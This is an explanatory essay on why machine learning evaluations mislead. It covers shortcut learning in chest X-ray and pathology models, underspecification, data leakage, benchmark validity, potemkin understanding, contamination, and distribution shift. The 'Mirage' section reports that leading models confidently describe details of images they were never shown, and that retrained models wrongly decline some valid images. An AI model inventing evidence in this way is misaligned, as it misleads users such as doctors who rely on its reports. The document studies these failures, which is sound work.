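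For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. A bias towards answers the model is likely to produce is unlikely to explain this result, because an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples has a very low probability and the bias would have lowered its rank. The probe's training examples may well have encouraged such a bias, since the correct ones were the model's default answers and the wrong ones came from more random sampling.

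This is good evidence that the model's weights contain information missing from its answers. It does not establish that the model believes the hidden answer, because on Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria a belief has to guide the output, and here the information had too little influence to produce the right answer even once. Ranking is also closer to recognition than to recall, because someone else has to supply the answer first.

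The probe's practical benefit is limited for the same reason. When Gekhman and colleagues used it to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2 per cent for the model's default answer to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 per cent if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but a user would have to know the correct answer already to add it.

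## How can a model be right for the wrong reasons?

Gekhman and colleagues found that some facts inside language models had too little influence on the models' answers. Other information can have too much influence, as when Vandenburgh's bird classifier labels a warbler "gull" because of the water behind it. The water is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but has no lasting connection to it. Chest X-rays can contain many shortcuts because hospitals differ in how they take scans and in how many of their patients are ill.

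### Two hospitals

Suppose an engineer trains a pneumonia classifier on scans from two hospitals and tests it on 2,000 held-out scans, 1,000 from each. At hospital A, 80 per cent of the patients have pneumonia, compared with 10 per cent at hospital B. The classifier has learned to recognise the hospital, perhaps from the lettering on the scans, and labels patients as ill if their scans come from A.

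| Hospital | Ill | Healthy | Output for every patient | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | Ill | 800 |
| B | 100 | 900 | Healthy | 900 |

The rule is right about 1,700 of the 2,000 patients, or 85 per cent. To find its AUROC, we pair each of the 900 ill patients with each of the 1,100 healthy ones, which makes 990,000 pairs. The rule ranks 800 × 900 = 720,000 of them correctly. In another 250,000, both patients come from the same hospital and tie, so each pair counts as half:

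AUROC = (720,000 + 125,000) / 990,000 = 0.85

Within either hospital, the rule gives every patient the same score, so every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5. Accuracy hides this failure. The rule is right 80 per cent of the time at A and 90 per cent at B only because most patients at A are ill and most at B are healthy.

Which hospital a patient is in is evidence about their chance of being ill, and a good doctor would take it into account. But doctors at A already have that information. They need to know which of their patients are ill, and the classifier can't help with that.

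### From pneumonia to Covid-19

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case much like this one, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of scans from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2 per cent from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent from a network in Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH scans by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

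A neural network trained to detect pneumonia on scans from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new scans from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Differences between the two hospitals had inflated the pooled score. Within a single hospital, where those differences couldn't help, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It therefore detected pneumonia about as well in Indiana as it did at the two original hospitals when they were tested separately.

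Another network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of Mount Sinai and NIH scans, so the hospital was available as a cue. To test its effect, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network did about as well on scans from Indiana as on new scans from the hospitals it was trained on. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score on the two hospitals' combined scans rose, but its score on the Indiana scans did not.

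Many early Covid-19 detectors had a more extreme version of this problem, because their developers took all the positive scans from one source and all the negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained a network on data combined in the same way, with 408 positive scans from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The network lost half of its predictive performance on scans from other hospitals.

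One difference between the sources was the style of the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between positive and negative scans. The network's estimated odds of Covid-19 rose when a scan received a marker typical of the positive source and fell when it received one typical of the negative source. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

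### Shortcuts in current medical models

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, which developers train on a large collection of data and then adapt to particular tasks. Recent studies still find signs of shortcuts in these systems, even though a larger collection might be expected to dilute the peculiarities of any one hospital.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes an evaluation by de Jong and colleagues of ten foundation models for pathology, which analyse microscope images of tissue. Using nine of the ten models, a classifier could predict with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy which medical centre had supplied an image. The models' errors also followed similarities between images from the same centre, which suggests that the centre affected their outputs. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that no model was robust across all samples,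 but that shortcuts did less harm to models influenced more by biological similarity than by the medical centre.

Treatment can also leave a shortcut in an image. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The network was therefore worse at finding patients who had not yet been treated, who most need the diagnosis.

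In MedCLIP, a foundation model trained on chest X-rays and medical reports, Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap, 0.840 for patients labelled as having a drain against 0.812 for those labelled as having none. This is weak evidence that the model ignores drains, because if the labels were right, drains could not separate the ill from the healthy within either group. The labels were also unreliable, and of five images the researchers checked by eye, three showed a drain despite the label "no drain".

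### Testing at a new hospital

External validation means testing a finished model on cases from a place that supplied none of its training data. It is still uncommon. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies and could confirm independent external validation in 173 (24.5 per cent). Only ten reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty.

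A model may score lower at the new hospital even if it did not use a shortcut, because the patients may be harder to diagnose or the labels may mean something different. To test whether the labels explained the drop, DeGrave and colleagues counted scans from their external dataset as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19. The drop in performance remained.

A good score at a new hospital doesn't rule out a shortcut, since the same shortcut may work there too. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays taken at hospitals they have never trained on. If Covid-19 were more common among men at both the training hospital and the new one, a detector could score better at both by recognising men.

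The choice of score matters too. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH scans and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The average AUROC of one network, DenseNet-121, fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on a different set of findings, probably because the labels there were more accurate.

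The cut-offs for calling a scan positive transferred much less well. The cut-off for oedema, or fluid in the lungs, caught 42.4 per cent of cases at NIH but only 0.8 per cent at Stanford, although the network still ranked the Stanford patients well. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would not have noticed that the detector missed nearly every case.

### Changing one feature at a time

A new hospital differs from the old one in many ways, so external validation can't show which difference mattered. Editing an image can show whether a particular feature matters, if the edit changes only that feature. Adding a realistic disease is harder than swapping a marker. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a chosen finding, such as a lung mass, to a real X-ray. A radiologist and a trainee examined 800 edited scans and judged 93 per cent of them realistic.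 For the six findings that the researchers kept for their main tests, the requested change appeared in 89 to 99 per cent of scans.

Cooke and colleagues then compared four models' outputs before and after the edits. Adding one finding changed every model's estimates for the others. In the foundation model ElixrB, estimates for pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Another foundation model, Ark+, relied least on such shortcuts, but adding a lung mass still raised its estimates for all the other findings by 20 to 58 points. The models seem to have learned that a patient with one visible problem probably has others, which is often true but does not help a doctor tell the problems apart.

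The edits sometimes changed more than they should have. For most findings, RoentMod also produced an enlarged heart in 35 to 50 per cent of scans, so some of the higher estimates for an enlarged heart were correct. The edits may also leave traces that a radiologist can't see but a network can detect. It would help to compare these edits with ones that should make no difference, as the marker swap does.

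### Encoding a cue without relying on it

Researchers can also train a probe to predict the hospital or scanner from a model's activations. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) shows how easily people can misread the result. Rahbar probed several brain MRI models on scans of 546 people from six sites, scoring the probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a model trained on about 41,000 brain scans, the probe of the last layer scored 0.948 at predicting the site. No probe for age, sex or diagnosis scored above 0.41.

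Rahbar tested whether this result arose because the model had learned to recognise sites during training, using two negative controls, which repeat the test without the supposed cause. An untrained copy of the network, with random weights, scored 0.956. The raw scan, shrunk to a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 points and put through no network, scored 0.95. The site was therefore detectable in the scans themselves, and training had not added to the signal.

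Negative controls show where a signal comes from, but not whether the model relies on it. In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) investigated whether brain MRI models fail on new data because they encode the source of each scan. They compared eight ways of turning a scan into a list of numbers, including four foundation models, on 17 public datasets. Probes identified the source dataset with 84 to 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 6 per cent for guessing.

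The researchers then trained classifiers on 16 datasets to recognise the type of MRI scan and tested them on the one left out. If encoding the source caused failures, the model that encoded it most strongly should have done worst. Instead, the foundation model 3DINO encoded the source most strongly, at 95 per cent, and was also the most accurate on new datasets, at 72 per cent. SAM-Med3D reached 69 per cent, and the other six scored between 44 and 55 per cent.

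Luu and Tuchinov instead traced the failures to the direction that separated one scan type from another. In most of the models, this direction varied between datasets, so a classifier trained on some datasets used the wrong direction on a new dataset. Truth probes that work on one kind of question and fail on another may have a similar problem.

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports a similar result for privacy. In one large collection of chest X-rays, how strongly a model encoded a patient's age, race and sex was practically unrelated to how vulnerable that patient's privacy was. To show that a model relies on a cue, a researcher needs a test like the marker swap, or cases where the cue and the disease are no longer correlated.

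### Can saliency maps reveal errors?

A saliency map is a heat map showing which parts of an image contributed most to a model's output. DeGrave and colleagues first noticed the side markers on such maps, then swapped the markers to confirm their effect. Some developers also show a map beside each prediction, assuming that a doctor will notice if the model has used the wrong part of the scan.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps can identify individual errors at a new hospital. Each of their two networks made 303,768 decisions about whether a scan showed a particular finding. For each map, they calculated

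enrichment = share of the highlighting inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest covers half the image and contains 80 per cent of the highlighting, the enrichment is 1.6. If plausible maps accompany correct outputs, enrichment should be higher when the network is right. The researchers compared enrichment with the network's confidence, which is the distance between its score and the cut-off. The table gives the AUROC for each measure in separating DenseNet-121's true positives from its false positives.

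| Hospital | Enrichment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Enrichment was no better than chance at telling right outputs from wrong ones at NIH and Stanford, and in Hanoi it was less useful than confidence. Adding it to an error detector tuned at NIH never raised the AUROC by more than 0.011, for either network at any hospital, and it made the DenseNet-121 detector worse in Hanoi. At NIH, after accounting for confidence, highlighting concentrated on the chest was slightly more common when the output was wrong. In Hanoi it was more common when the output was right, so the detector adjusted its estimates there in the wrong direction.

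In Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of the network's positive results were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50.3 per cent. Enrichment is a crude measure of plausibility, since highlighting a chest drain would count as plausible because the drain is inside the chest. A doctor might notice the drain, but would still need another test to learn whether it had changed the output. Saliency maps are more useful for suggesting shortcuts that researchers can then test with edited images.

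### Equal scores, different models

In the Covid-19 data, the rules "shows signs of Covid-19" and "comes from the first source" fitted the labels equally well. Testing a network on held-out scans from the same two sources could not have shown which rule it had learned. Which rule a network learns in such a case depends on its inductive bias, meaning the kind of rule it tends to learn when several fit the data, and sometimes on luck.

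In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores. They distinguish this from cases where a model needs the shortcut to get the best score. For example, one skin lesion classifier relied on ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, in which case a classifier that ignored the ink would have scored lower on the test. When a procedure is underspecified, a model without the shortcut can score just as well, but the procedure does not ensure that the engineer gets that model.

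D'Amour and colleagues trained ten classifiers of diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random starting values of some weights. The classifiers' AUROCs varied significantly more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all were between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent accurate.

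They then measured how much a pronoun's gender affected how likely each version was to link it to a profession, and compared this effect with the share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions relied on stereotypes much more than others. More accurate versions relied on stereotypes hardly more than less accurate ones, which suggests that the task did not require them.

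Luck in training also makes small differences between models hard to interpret. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons between medical imaging methods, assuming that each method's score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The difference between two methods then has a standard deviation of at least √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, however large the test set. On that assumption, a method that leads by one point has about a 24 per cent chance of being no better than its rival.

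Sanchez and colleagues conclude that researchers can be confident in a lead only if it exceeds about three points. They based the one-point figure on datasets of a few hundred scans, and the variation may be smaller in larger datasets.

### When the test data leak

Shortcuts and underspecification can mislead researchers even when they have tested a model correctly on held-out data. In data leakage, the test itself is faulty because the model benefits from information it would not have in real use. For example, scans of one patient may appear in both the training and the test data, or researchers may use the whole dataset to fill in missing values before they split it. An input may also stand in for the outcome, as a chest drain does for a collapsed lung that doctors have already found. Leakage can also raise language models' test scores when benchmark questions appear in their training text.

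In the latest count, from May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* lists 41 papers that found leakage in 30 scientific fields, affecting 648 studies. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) had earlier listed 294 affected studies in 17 fields. The increase does not show that leakage is becoming more common, because the total grows whenever somebody reviews another field.

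*Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that the true number of affected papers is far higher, because systematic reviews in many fields find leakage in most of the papers they sample. One review of machine learning in law found it in 156 of 171 papers.

Leakage can invalidate a study's conclusion. Four political science papers reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression in any of the four papers.

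### Removing shortcuts

Engineers can often reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut if they know what it is and have recorded it for every training case. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays chosen so that a patient's sex predicted the diagnosis 95 per cent of the time. They tested the networks on scans where sex and diagnosis were unrelated, and on scans where the relationship was reversed. The table gives AUROCs for some of the methods they compared.

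| Method | Sex and diagnosis unrelated | Relationship reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Rebalancing: repeat the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial training: penalise features that reveal sex | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Separation: keep features for sex and diagnosis independent | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Rebalancing and separation together | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The uncorrected network did slightly worse than chance when the relationship was reversed. Rebalancing, the simplest method, did almost as well as the best combination of methods. The rebalanced network relied on sex much less but still encoded it, since a classifier could predict sex from the features the network used for diagnosis with 67 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent before rebalancing.

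Rebalancing only works if the training data include some of the rare cases. It could not have fixed the Covid-19 detectors, because the source of the positive scans contained no negative scans to repeat.

Removing a cue from a model after training has been less successful. Luu and Tuchinov applied four removal methods to each of their eight representations. One method reduced the accuracy of identifying the dataset from at least 84 per cent to at most 26 per cent in all seven neural networks. But none of the 32 combinations significantly improved recognition of scan types in new datasets, and seven made it significantly worse. The features that distinguished the datasets also carried information about the scan type, so removing those features damaged that information. In pathology, *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* describes a study of 20 foundation models in which correcting both the images' colours and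 the models' features did not eliminate the drop in performance between medical centres.

Cooke and colleagues changed the training data instead, by adding edited X-rays to real ones. This raised the AUROC by 3 to 19 per cent in internal tests, and by 1 to 11 per cent for five of the six findings in external tests. The edited X-rays also created a smaller shortcut in the opposite direction. Each edit added only one finding, so the retrained model tended to underestimate the chance of a second finding when one was already present.

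## Does a benchmark measure the ability it is named for?

The pneumonia networks in the previous section scored well partly because their tests rewarded recognising the hospital. Tests of language models can have a similar weakness. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and its name often refers to something much broader, such as "reasoning" or "medical knowledge". A high score shows that a model can answer questions like these, but it may not show that the model has the named ability. A benchmark has construct validity to the extent that it measures the ability it is meant to measure.

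### Four kinds of evidence

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in a 1955 paper. A construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as anxiety or mathematical ability. A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores support claims about the construct. For a test of mathematical reasoning, the evidence could include:

- Content: the questions cover all the important parts of the ability. A test made up of arithmetic word problems leaves out geometry and proof.
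- Convergent evidence: models that do well on this test also do well on other tests of mathematical reasoning.
- Discriminant evidence: scores agree less closely with scores on tests of other abilities, such as history trivia. If they agree just as closely, the test may measure only a general ability to do well on benchmarks.
- Predictive evidence: scores forecast performance at something people care about, such as finding the errors in students' proofs.

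*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a gap in a benchmark's content. AIME is a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses those questions cannot show how well a model would handle larger numbers.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark developers provide such evidence. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, screened those for relevance and left 522. Expert reviewers, 29 in all, kept 445 of them and recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, where its questions came from, how it scored answers and what its authors concluded. When two reviewers coded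 the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

Only 16.0 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Suppose two models answer 200 questions and get 82 and 79 per cent right. Each score has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 4 points, which is more than the 3-point lead, so the lead could be due to chance. Close scores are common among the best models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which were highly saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were too close together to separate them well.

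Many benchmarks also used whatever questions were easy to obtain, a practice called convenience sampling. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3 per cent relied on it entirely and another 27.0 per cent in part, although their recommendations mention only the second figure. Most papers (78.2 per cent) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent gave any evidence of construct validity.

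The review ends with a checklist of eight recommendations, which Bean and colleagues apply to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Clear, but combines reading comprehension with logical reasoning |
| Measure only that ability | Arithmetic slips can also lower the score |
| Choose representative questions | Varied, but without reworded versions |
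| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Its authors wrote new questions |
| Prepare for leaks into training data | Needs a secret set of questions |
| Use statistics to compare models | Reports repeated runs and their variation |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis |
| Justify construct validity | Doesn't explain how school problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

The review concludes that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics and that claims about "logical reasoning" need more support. It covers only benchmarks from academic conferences, so it may have missed some that AI companies released without peer review.

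### Finding abilities in a table of scores

Convergent and discriminant evidence both depend on correlations, so researchers can measure them if many models have taken many tests. The usual tool is a latent factor model, which psychologists developed for human test scores. It assumes that a model's score on test i depends on a few hidden abilities:

score_i = L_i1 × f_1 + L_i2 × f_2 + … + e_i

f_1 and f_2 are the model's levels of two abilities, or factors. The loadings L_i1 and L_i2 show how much test i depends on each ability, and e_i is error specific to that test, such as the effect of a confusing answer format. Only the scores are known, so software estimates the rest by finding the values that best reproduce the correlations between tests. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, they should load heavily on the same factor, and a history quiz should load on it much less.

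A simple average of test scores cannot show whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named for. A model that scores 90 per cent in mathematics and 50 in history has the same average as one that scores 50 in mathematics and 90 in history. The average also combines the model's abilities with errors specific to each test.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied factor models to the scores of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. In a standard factor model, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the factors explained, and language models with more weights tended to score higher on it. Kearns concludes that this factor is a proxy for model size, not an ability.

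He then built a version in which size affects every ability and scores follow an S-shaped curve from the guessing rate up to 100 per cent. Three main factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the explained variation. The first was strongest in simple counting and formula reading, the second in common sense and short chains of reasoning, and the third in tracking changes over several steps.

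It is less clear that the new version separates ability from size. When Kearns kept the S-shaped curve but left out size, the split was almost the same (41, 37 and 14 per cent), so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. All three new factors still rose with size, and one followed it more closely than the original factor did.

The prediction test was also inconclusive. Kearns hid each task in turn and predicted the top fifth of scores on it. His model's average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for an earlier method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). A single task accounts for about 70 per cent of the difference.

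The sample may also contain less information than its size suggests. Kearns kept every model with complete results, but he mentions an earlier study of the same leaderboard that removed redundant models, reducing 3,862 to 591. The leaderboard closed in March 2025, so his factors may not describe the strongest current models.

The method is still a useful check on a benchmark's name. If one general factor explains most scores, a test of "common sense" needs to predict something that a general score does not, a requirement called incremental validity. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) says that too little research has examined how well commonsense benchmarks predict performance on more realistic tasks.

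### Potemkin understanding

Factor models use only scores, so they cannot show how a system reached its answers. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up past observations and scores 83 per cent on a test. The other uses Newton's equation, which ignores air resistance, and scores 76 per cent. The first system understands more if understanding consists of performance, but the second may understand more if performance is only evidence of understanding.

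Examiners usually treat a person's performance on a test as evidence of understanding. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, try to explain why this works for people and why it may fail for language models. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every likely misunderstanding.

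An interpretation f of a concept sorts possible examples and definitions into valid and invalid ones, and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of S is f*. A language model might agree with f* on S but differ from it elsewhere in ways no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. If models can have potemkin understanding, a keystone set that works for people is not a valid test for models.

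The experiment used definitions as the keystones. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly to classify examples, write new ones that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. The "potemkin rates" were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The paper doubles the classification error rate so that random guessing scores 1, which means about 28 per cent of classifications were wrong, compared with 40 per cent of answers on the other tasks.

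In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates its rhymes. Asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it tried to rhyme "out" with "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered no.

To measure such contradictions, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models for examples of a concept and then, in a separate query, whether each example was valid. On the same doubled scale, the rate of disagreement ranged from 0.02 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. In a broader automated test, models wrote, answered and graded their own questions on subjects where they had already answered correctly. The average rate was 0.62, and o3-mini scored 0.66. The researchers present this result as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses cases where a model grades its own wrong answer as right. But a careless slip or an ambiguous question could also produce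 a disagreement, so the result may not be a true lower bound.

The LessWrong commentary *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* argues that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. It also points out that the study had no human comparison group, although its argument depends on people not failing in this way. The commentary criticises the psychology examples, which came from a Reddit forum and were labelled by experts hired online. It also objects to the doubling of the rates, but it halves all three main rates when the study doubled only the classification rate.

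Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer the point about definitions. In a stricter test, they also required a model to classify four examples correctly before crediting it with a concept. The share of concepts on which it then got ten more classifications right rose from 19 to 40 per cent. Ten in a row is a severe standard, since someone who is right 90 per cent of the time would meet it only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). The experiment shows that a good definition is weak evidence that these models can use a concept. It does not show that their failures are unlike human ones, because there are no human results on the same tasks.

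All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for the strongest current models. Newer studies still report related failures. In *CNeo-Bench* (2026), models often described a new Chinese word correctly but could not restore the expression it came from. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes 78 cases in which two reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one non-reasoning model rejected. In some cases, the reasoning models seem to have filled in the missing part from background knowledge. This shows that reasoning can cause such errors, but counting only these cases doesn't show that it makes models worse overall.

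### Has the model seen the questions?

A benchmark can also lose validity after it is published. Contamination occurs when its questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The model may then recall answers it was meant to work out. Outsiders who don't have access to the training data look for contamination by changing the questions.

One way to test for contamination is to rewrite the benchmark's questions, for example by changing the names and numbers in an arithmetic problem. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrases or new names changed scores drastically. A lower score on the rewritten questions does not prove contamination, because the new versions may be harder or the model may be sensitive to wording. It helps to compare the results with those of a model that cannot have seen the originals. Suppose that model's score falls from 70 to 68 per cent, while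 a newer model's falls from 90 to 80. If the rewriting made the questions about 2 points harder for both, the other 8 points of the newer model's fall suggest that it had memorised some of the originals.

A second method is to write new questions of the same kind and keep them private. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new problems similar to GSM8K, a result they take as a likely sign of contamination. This comparison also depends on the two sets being equally difficult. Outsiders cannot check private questions for errors, and a company may be able to record the questions when a tester sends them to its model.

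The third method uses questions newer than the model. LiveBench, for example, draws on recent sources and scores answers against objective solutions. New questions may still resemble old ones, and they stop being new when developers train the next model. A model that can search the web may also find the answers during the test.

A benchmark can become a poor test through heavy use, even if no question leaks. Developers keep the training methods that raise its score, much as an engineer who tests twenty models on the same held-out data keeps the luckiest. None of these checks can rule out contamination in future models, because a new model may have trained on questions its predecessor never saw. An old result, good or bad, is therefore little guide to contamination in the strongest current models.

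### Answering image questions without the image

A model may get an uncontaminated question right without using the ability the question is meant to test. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) therefore distinguishes between a benchmark that predicts performance and one that separates the intended mechanism from other ways of getting a good score. For questions about images, a simple way to test this is to remove the image.

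In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, by asking about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time. With added instructions typical of benchmark tests, most did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked to diagnose patients from missing medical images, it reported diseases far more often than normal results.

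The researchers then removed the images from six benchmarks and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

When the images were removed, four leading models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. This ratio, the mirage score, ranged from 60 to 99 per cent across benchmarks, with medical benchmarks towards the top. Guessing inflates the ratios somewhat because it also earns marks. For example, on questions with four options, a model that scores 80 per cent with images and 60 per cent without them has a mirage score of 75 per cent. Guessing alone would earn about 25 per cent, and subtracting that from both accuracies lowers the ratio to 35/55, or 64 per cent.

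Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion weights, on the public questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading image model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The training and test questions evidently shared patterns that let the model answer many of them without the images. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

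A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one, just as a doctor might guess many diagnoses from a patient's history and still look at the scan. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that an answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, so researchers must compare its answers with and without the image. A stricter test is to replace the image with one that has a different right answer, like swapping the gull for a warbler in Vandenburgh's example.

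*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to training. Suppose the wording of some yes-or-no questions makes "yes" right 90 per cent of the time. A model that ignores the images can give "yes" a probability of 90 per cent and have an average −log p penalty of 0.33, while one that reads them perfectly has a penalty of 0. If "yes" is right 99 per cent of the time, the penalty for ignoring the images is only 0.06. The more predictable the answers are from the text, the less a model can reduce its penalty by using the images. Ordinary training data also contain no examples with missing or mismatched images, so the model doesn't learn to point them out.

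Ahmed and colleagues found that images added between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points to accuracy, depending on which of ten subject areas the questions covered. For 46.1 per cent of the questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. A typical model would score lower, because a question counted if any one of the five got it right.

Later models can use the same clues in a question's wording, so the strongest current models probably still score high without images. The tendency to describe missing images could change, because it depends on training. Ahmed and colleagues retrained ten open-weight models with blank and wrong images, for which the correct response was to decline. Before retraining, the models treated such images as valid evidence 45 to 88 per cent of the time. Afterwards they did so 3 to 18 per cent of the time, mostly when the wrong image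 was of the same general kind as the right one. The retraining also made them decline some valid images. Across four training runs, one model declined between 3.5 and 25 per cent of them.

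## Can a model be right about cases unlike any it was trained on?

A benchmark can be a valid test of an ability but only for cases like its own questions. People also use models on less familiar cases, such as patients in another country or a heatwave hotter than any on record. A model's accuracy on these cases depends on how they differ from its training data. Weather forecasting gives unusually good evidence on this, because forecasters soon learn how accurate each forecast was and can compare AI models with programs that calculate the weather from physical laws.

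### Three kinds of distribution shift

New cases can differ from the training distribution in their inputs, in how common each outcome is, or in the relation between the two.

- Covariate shift: the inputs change, but a given input still has the same chance of each outcome. An example is a bird classifier trained on sunny photographs and used in fog.
- Label shift: some outcomes become more or less common, but cases with each outcome look the same as before. During an epidemic, more patients have pneumonia, but pneumonia looks no different on an X-ray.
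- Concept shift: the relation between input and outcome changes, as it did for Covid-19 symptoms when the virus mutated.

Label shift is the easiest to correct if the new rates are known. Suppose a calibrated classifier reads a scan and gives the patient a 50 per cent chance of pneumonia, in a hospital where 10 per cent of patients have it. If that share rises to 30 per cent, the odds of pneumonia before the scan is read rise from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 3.86. The odds after the scan is read rise by the same factor, from 1 to 3.86, which is a probability of 79 per cent.

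An engineer can address covariate shift by retraining the model with more weight on examples that resemble the new cases, but only if the training data contain such examples. Detecting concept shift requires new outcomes, because the inputs may look the same as before.

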